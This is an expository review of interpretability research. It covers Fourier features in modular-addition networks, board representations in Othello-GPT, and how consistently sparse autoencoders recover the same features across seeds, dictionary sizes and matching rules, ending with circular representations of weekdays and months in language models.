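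The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Doubling every number modulo 113 shuffles the symbols but preserves every sum, because if $a+b=c$ then $2a+2b=2c$. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the task stays the same, but a wave of frequency $k$ becomes one of frequency $2k$. Other multipliers can turn any frequency into any other. In line with this, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied 151 networks, most of which used three to five frequencies, and found the frequencies spread roughly evenly over all possible values. Two networks can therefore have different features even when researchers have described both correctly.

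The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its design. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) contrasts transformers with a simpler one-layer network that uses every frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number drops once the network can learn its own representation of the inputs or has more than one hidden layer, and then grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They propose that all these networks run one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. On this account, networks trained from different seeds share an algorithm but differ in their particular frequencies, which a researcher needs to know to edit a given network.

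*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that changing the learning rule makes a network depend on more frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves instead of cosines also solve the task perfectly when they are wide enough.

Fourier features of some kind recur widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image-generating network that had learned to add pictures of numbers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) observed that each neuron in trained two-layer networks settles on a single frequency. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not necessarily do so.

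### Three accounts of one layer

Knowing which Fourier features enter and leave a layer doesn't explain how the layer computes its output. Researchers have given three successive accounts of what the MLP layer in these networks does.

The first account was that the layer multiplies, computing the products in the trigonometric identities, such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. Nanda and colleagues found that the sums in the identities explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the layer's activations along the ten directions that the output weights use. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of such products, the loss rose by only 3%. This is good evidence about the layer's output, but they obtained it by running every possible input. The account also did not explain how the layer multiplies, since a ReLU neuron has no operation for multiplying.

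After work on other toy networks, one of the researchers proposed a mechanism based on the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

A group of ReLU neurons can approximate a square with a series of bent lines, so two such groups could multiply two numbers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network by hand that does modular addition in this way, using eight bent lines to approximate a square to within 1/49. The construction shows that a network could work this way, but the proposal remained a guess about how the trained network works.

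The third account came from a transformer variant that Zhong, Liu and colleagues introduced in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally, so the MLP layer receives the midpoint between two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees, which is half the angle of the right answer. The midpoint always lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the layer can find the answer by doubling the angle. Because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite, their midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre. For exact opposites such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre itself and has no angle. Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the pizza algorithm and used the name clock algorithm for the one that multiplies.

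They had confirmed the doubling by running every input. Yip and colleagues looked for it in the weights. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle, $\phi$, and they found that its output weights are tuned to almost exactly $2\phi$. The angles of the neurons are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. The bent-line account gives no reason to expect either pattern. In the hand-built network, the neurons that compute the squares for one frequency lie along four lines and differ in where they bend. The evenly spread angles suggested that the layer's sum over neurons approximates an integral over all angles:

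$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score the network has to compute. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. They also used the account to calculate, from the weights alone, an upper limit on this error that holds for every input. The limit was loose, at 48 to 70%, but calculating one from a description that only listed inputs and outputs would have required going through them all. The account doesn't fit every network. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Of those 100, 78 had output angles that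 closely followed twice the input angle at all frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced angles.

Whether the integral also describes the original transformer, which has learned attention, depends on how similar that design is to the fixed-attention one. Zhong and colleagues considered them different because the score of the right answer depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts, only in the fixed-attention network. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, instead examined the neurons' inputs in hundreds of networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that both designs produced the filled disc of midpoints that belongs to the pizza algorithm, and concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

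Output scores may be the weaker evidence of which algorithm a network runs. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in a fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which made up for the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers. The network's output therefore resembled the clock algorithm's, even though most of the layer ran the pizza algorithm.

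### Othello: the right board in the wrong terms

Board games have more complicated rules than modular addition, but the contents of each square are obvious candidate features. Earlier work had shown that language models trained on chess moves learn to make legal moves and seem to keep track of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined the internals of a model trained on Othello moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own.

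Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the list of moves, such as "C5, D6", without a board or the rules, and has to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

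Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations until the output of one of these nonlinear probes matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. They concluded that the model uses a representation of the board, but not a simple linear one.

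In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

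The change of labels matters so much because colour is the product of two simpler variables. Let $s$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $s \times p$ is +1, so the black cases are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Any weighted sum of $s$ and $p$ has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so no threshold on that sum can separate black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which explains why it succeeded.

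The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. After this edit, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier editing method and 2.72 with no edit. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which is a natural way to build a board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

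In hindsight, the rules suggest these features. A legal move must trap the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so the model can use the same weights for both players if it stores the board relative to the player who is moving. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that people naturally picture the board in black and white, whereas the model plays both sides in turn. Li and colleagues knew the contents of every square at every move and still began with the wrong features. This also supports Elhage and colleagues' point that linearity depends on the choice of features.

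Later checks have mostly strengthened the case for mine and yours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses where discs were placed but ignores all flips. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so its 75% accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine-and-yours probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear mine-and-yours probes also work in models trained on variants of the rules, including models trained on two games at once. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

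If the activations held a second copy of the board, a researcher might find one copy while the model used the other. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second copy by deleting the probe's directions after the fifth layer and training a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options. This rules out another linear copy at that layer, though a linear probe would miss a nonlinear one.

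Even the right description of the board doesn't account for everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, although they had expected the model to work out the board first and then the legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so they suggest that it also has a shortcut, perhaps one that uses the empty squares and a few facts about their surroundings.

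All these probes used labels, but an SAE has to find the board without them. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites an early attempt, a research report in which, according to its title, SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. Linear probes show that the model has a direction for nearly every square, so the shortfall is hard to blame on the model. The count also depends on the list of features used for scoring. An SAE with a perfect latent for "mine" on every square would score poorly against a list of black and white discs, and researchers who had only that list would wrongly blame the SAE.

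### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can avoid searching for features by building them into the network. They write a short program in a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do, and a compiler translates it into the weights of a transformer without any training. Each variable of the program gets its own part of the residual stream. The network computes with these variables, so they are the correct features by construction, and researchers can check directly whether a method recovers them.

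The usual objection to compiled networks is that they are too tidy. A compiler has no need for superposition, and it doesn't produce the leftover structure that training does. The first modular-addition transformer had an almost unused sixth frequency, and Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in the input weights of a network that relied on three others. Using only the extra circles, the network answered 16.7% of sums correctly, compared with 99.7% using only the main ones.

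In modular addition, hand-built and trained networks can differ even in the algorithm they use. The hand-built network that multiplies using approximate squares resembles a compiled one, since a person chose its features and wrote the weights to match. It gives the right answers, and a method that recovered its squares would have passed a fair test. The trained networks that Yip and colleagues examined use neurons tuned to angles around a circle, which nobody had thought to build in, so the same method would have to find those neurons instead.

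## Language models: whether repeated decompositions find the same features

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers often check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against each other. If a layer has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should return the same directions, even if they start from different random weights or differ in size. Published agreement rates range from about 1% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers trained the SAEs and what they counted as a match.

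### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the rows of the encoder matrix $W$, which help determine when each latent fires, and once on the decoder directions $d_j$, which the latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

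By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and for those with more latents active at once, and higher after longer training.

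Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when the latent fired. The latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the first latent.

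### How the matching rule changes the percentage

Other researchers count matches differently. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Four common rules give different answers for this one pair of dictionaries:

- **Nearest neighbour:** a latent counts if any latent in the other SAE has a similarity of at least 0.7. A1 and A2 can both claim B1, so agreement is 67%.
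- **One-to-one pairing:** the best overall pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Only the first pair reaches 0.7, so agreement is 33%.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours:** each latent must be the other's closest match. B1 is closest to A1, which leaves A2 without a match, so agreement is again 33%.
- **Mean similarity:** this is the average over the one-to-one pairs, with no threshold. Here it is 0.63.

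When latents are matched between real SAEs, allowing two latents to share a partner makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the nearest-neighbour and one-to-one rules picked out almost the same set of latents, and Paulo and Belrose also saw little difference. The similarity threshold matters much more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two SAEs and found that the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 83.5% of latents. The figure fell to 28.9% when they also required a similarity of 0.7 in both.

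Averages can also mislead when they are compared with percentages of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a consistency of 0.80 for SAEs on Pythia-160M, but this is a mean similarity, whereas the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model is a share of latents. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, used a dictionary half the size on a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

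### Too little data, and starting weights in common

The lowest figures come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), a study of pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. The study compared SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Across three models with one or two billion parameters, pruned and unpruned, only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents were mutual nearest neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.7.

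The amount of training data is a better explanation for such a low figure than the matching rule. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens (words or word fragments), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Borobia and colleagues' matching rule is unlikely to be the cause, since it ignores the encoder and is in that respect looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues also point to the amount of data. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By the strict rule, 2.2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well using directions that a longer run would mostly replace.

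Shared starting weights can instead make agreement look too high. When Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs for lightly pruned models with SAEs for the original model, they typically found 50 to 80% agreement. They took the gap between this and the 1.1 to 3.9% as evidence that they were measuring a real effect of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference. If the SAEs for the pruned models also started from seed 0, many latents may have matched because training had barely moved them. That would also help explain the study's most surprising result, that rarely active latents survived pruning best, since training adjusts those latents least often.

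The same concern may apply to the work on more data. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose discount an earlier report of matching features across the layers of Gemma 2 because they learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

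### Which latents come back

Some latents recur across SAEs much more often than others, which an average over all latents doesn't show. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept only the 64 strongest for each input. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training shrank this unstable 10%, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

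The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Switching off the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

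The unstable latents still had structure, however. Their directions lay in a lower-dimensional subspace of activation space than those of the stable latents, and the subspace found with one seed accounted well for the unstable directions found with another. Different runs may therefore find the same subspace but represent it with different directions. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data with 80 features spread across a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different small sets of directions can reconstruct any point in a plane.

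This shows that the mechanism is possible, but the region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's full dimension, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some latents may be unstable for another reason.

A later result also complicates this account. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in others. They found that latents in crowded regions tended to be more stable than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable latent from an SAE on Pythia-70M, the stable one had the more similar neighbours about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated directions, while a crowded region would leave room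 for different choices.

Accidental matches might be more likely in a crowded region, so Lim and colleagues checked when the latents fired. The activations of matched latents typically had a correlation of 0.90 across the test text, while those of the second-best match had almost none. The matches therefore seem genuine, at least in the sense that the latents respond to the same inputs, though Lim and colleagues note that this does not show that the latents play the same causal role. Both studies can be right if the unstable latents are spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions, but then the crowded plane in the synthetic test is a poor model of them.

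Both groups also found that allowing more active latents reduces agreement. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3.4% at $k=256$. Most latents in the $k=256$ SAE never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a further question: do larger SAEs add features to a smaller SAE's list, or replace the list with a different one? Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for units that are unique, complete and atomic, meaning that they do not break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they developed a method called SAE stitching, which turns a smaller SAE into a larger one step by step:

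1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE. This usually reduces the reconstruction error, because the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it usually increases the error, because the combined SAE now represents the same information twice.
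4. Group each reconstruction latent with the similar latents in both SAEs, then remove the smaller SAE's members of the group and insert the larger SAE's members in their place.

Leask and colleagues applied this to SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They found 657 novel latents when going from 768 to 1,536. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed activations unusually badly on text where that latent fired. This is good evidence that the smaller SAE had missed something, rather than representing the same thing more broadly.

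Another problem seen in the swaps in step 4 was that some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, as it did with the eggs and cubes described earlier.

### SAEs trained on SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large SAE for GPT-2 break down further. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's 49,152 decoder directions instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructed each decoder direction from about four of them.

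In their best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. To test whether such breakdowns generally make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

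These results show that many directions in a large dictionary share parts, but they are weaker evidence that the parts are the real features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Like other SAEs, the meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions. And even if a direction can be split into "scientist" and "Germany", later layers may still use "Einstein" as a single unit, which can only be discovered by examining or intervening on those layers.

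### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. In an early example that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Such splitting may be harmless, since someone who wants the broad feature can add the narrow latents together.

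Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent remains but no longer fires on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" latent's direction includes the L direction, the SAE can represent "lion" with one active latent instead of two. The L latent then doesn't fire on "lion", but it still fires on most other L words, so it looks like a complete L detector to anyone who inspects only a few examples.

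Chanin and colleagues introduced a way to measure both effects in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letter of a word as a property with known answers. According to the summary in *Tree SAE* (2026), the test begins with a linear probe, which finds the direction in the model's activations that represents the letter. A second probe, restricted to a few latents, selects the ones that best detect the letter. Researchers then count how often those latents miss a word that starts with that letter, which gives the absorption rate. To measure splitting, they add latents to the second probe one at a time and count the letter as split if an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

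Chanin and colleagues ran the test on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The SAEs varied widely in how well they detected first letters, and none did as well as an ordinary probe. In one case study, the letter's own latent did not fire, and the model used the letter information carried by the latent that had absorbed it. Changing the SAE's size and sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

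Absorption probably isn't the main reason different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, whereas agreement between seeds improves in both cases.

### Evidence that larger dictionaries keep the old features

The strongest evidence for a stable set of features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They then tested three predictions on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and a Llama-based text embedder, both of which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

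The first prediction is that larger SAEs keep the features of smaller ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for the Llama embedder had a match in all five larger SAEs. The figures were lower at some other sizes, such as 48.5% and 38.9% for SAEs with 32,768 latents, even though those latents needed a match in only two larger SAEs.

They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections, including one derived from Wikipedia and one with no Wikipedia data. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. Usually about 1% of PCA directions matched, and never more than 15%.

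The third prediction, about splitting, is that a broad feature should disappear as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further. For example, suppose there are three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", where every dog or cat is also a pet. An SAE with one latent for these features learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn all three features separately.

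Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini embedder. With 512 latents, one latent fired on 88 to 100% of the words in each of the groups "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39% of each of the other groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of each group, and the narrower prefixes also had separate latents.

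But the broad feature may have returned because the largest SAE could use more latents at a time, not because it was larger. It could use 128, while the SAE with 2,048 latents could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding on synthetic data that too low an L0 makes latents mix features.

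### Whether the studies conflict

Most of these results are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest:

| Study | Model | What varied | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% of 131,000 latents |
| Borobia and colleagues | Three small models | Seed | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1–3.9% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | Nearest neighbour in at least 95% of runs | 52% of 16,384 latents |
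| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Seed | Nearest neighbour in both other runs | 64% of 8,192 latents |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedder | Seed | One-to-one, decoder only | 92% of 512, 87% of 4,096, 54% of 32,768 latents |
| Peng and colleagues | Both embedders | Size | One-to-one, in every larger SAE | 69–73% of 4,096 latents |

Peng and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found that dictionaries trained from different seeds agree less as dictionary size grows. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found 54% agreement using decoder directions alone, while Paulo and Belrose found 42% on Pythia with the stricter rule. Results that seem to contradict each other differ partly because they come from dictionaries of different sizes.

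The studies compare SAEs of different sizes in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues measure how much of the smaller SAE reappears in the larger ones, while Leask and colleagues measure how much of the larger SAE is new. A larger SAE that keeps most of the smaller one's latents and adds others would produce both results, so the 657 novel latents are what Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. For Gemini, the 72.6% of 4,096 directions that reappear come to 2,974, or about 2% of the 131,072 latents in the largest SAE, so their persistence is weak evidence about the other 98%.

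The studies disagree about whether the latents of a large, well-trained SAE are atomic. Peng and colleagues predict that compounds such as "Einstein" will break up into their parts if the SAE is large enough and can use enough latents at once. Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 averaged 35 to 44 active latents at every size, so on this view the larger ones had too few. One could test this by training a large SAE on GPT-2 with more active latents and checking whether the compounds disappear.

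But that remedy might reduce agreement between seeds. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising $k$ from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%, and Lim and colleagues saw stability collapse at 256. In Peng and colleagues' own tests, raising $k$ to 128 in the Gemini SAEs with 4,096 latents cut the share that persisted from 72.6% to 58.7%. Nobody has shown that one setting can prevent both splitting and disagreement between seeds in a generative model.

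It is also unclear whether results from text embedders apply to language models. An embedder produces one vector for a whole text and is meant to place similar texts close together. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token and also carries information for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

### What agreement would prove

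Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the features are correct, because runs of the same method share its biases. PCA gives the same directions, up to sign, on every run over the same data, yet few researchers would call those directions the network's features. If an SAE's objective favours "red cube" over "red" and "cube", it does so with every seed. SAEs with too low an L0 could also agree on the same incorrect mixtures of features.

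Agreement is more informative when more has changed between the runs. A new seed tests only whether training gives the same result again. New training data is a harder test, which PCA fails and SAEs partly pass. Using a different network is a harder test still. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for the two embedders and found about 11,000 latents, out of 131,072 in each, whose activations on the same texts had a correlation of at least 0.7. But all these comparisons used the same kind of SAE, so they cannot rule out a bias in the method.

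When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the model acquires in training, and measuring it can reveal failures that readable descriptions hide. But stability doesn't show that the model computes with those latents, since structure in the text can pass into the activations without the model using it.

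Disagreement between runs does not prove that the features are wrong, either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data that had only 80 features. The SAEs matched the true features with a mean similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the true features but used its spare latents differently.

### The case for making consistency a priority

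Song and colleagues argue that researchers should still measure consistency routinely and try to improve it. If features change from run to run, other groups cannot replicate explanations built on them, and researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch. Much existing work assumes that features are stable, including attempts to steer a model or remove knowledge from it by editing particular latents. Consistency is also one of the few quality checks that need no list of correct features. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, consistency correlated with recovery of the true features.

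They also answer several objections. They argue that even if SAE features are merely a convenient way to divide up activations, the division is more useful if it stays the same. They reply to those who would rather study higher-level mechanisms that an account of a mechanism is hard to verify when its parts change between runs. They agree that a single run is good enough for exploration, but think that claims about safety or causes need features whose stability has been measured.

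It is getting easier to check which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from a single run, using neighbour crowding and five other statistics. Their predictor, fitted on Pythia-70M, worked almost as well on the larger Pythia-410M as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents that reappeared most often across many runs and trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable than the original ones and reconstructed activations almost as well.

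If developers start to select SAEs for consistency itself, they may choose worse ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the most stable SAEs were of the older type that penalises the total strength of latents, and they reconstructed activations worse than TopK SAEs with about as many active latents. A dictionary built only from stable latents may also omit the rarely active ones that a safety researcher needs to find a rare but dangerous behaviour. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, latents matched between runs had a mean similarity of 0.96 if they fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens, but only 0.51 if they fired fewer than three times.

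## Language models: features that are not single directions

An SAE describes every activation as a sum of single directions. If a network stores some properties in another form, every SAE will still describe them as directions, and agreement between SAEs won't reveal the mistake.

The simplest other form is a circle. A single direction $u$ carries one number, the strength of its feature. A circle needs two directions, $u$ and $v$, and the activation contains

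$$r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v)$$

where the angle $\theta$ is the value of the property and $r$ is how strongly it is present. Neither coordinate means much alone. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle starting from Monday, a cosine of −0.22 fits both Wednesday and Saturday.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) distinguishes features that need several dimensions from combinations of simpler features. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Its sine and cosine are not independent, because knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine, and they do occur together,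 because both are usually non-zero. Researchers use the broader term "feature manifold" for a smooth curve or surface on which position encodes a value.

An SAE can reconstruct a circle perfectly while splitting it among several latents. Latents can't be negative, so four of them, along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, can reconstruct every point. But a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 then needs two latents at strength 0.71, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, whereas a latent pointing straight at it would have a penalty of only $\lambda$. Averaged over the circle, the penalty for exact reconstruction is about $1.27\lambda$ with four evenly spaced latents, $1.05\lambda$ with eight and $1.01\lambda$ with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and found that they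 do spread their latents around it, each firing on its own arc, which is called tiling. Someone reading the 24 latents one at a time would see separate features and miss that they form a circle.

### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. When SAE latents tile a circle, neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those rebuilt from another.

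To test whether models use these circles, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 were given questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a probe to find a plane in which the day or month named in the question lay on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

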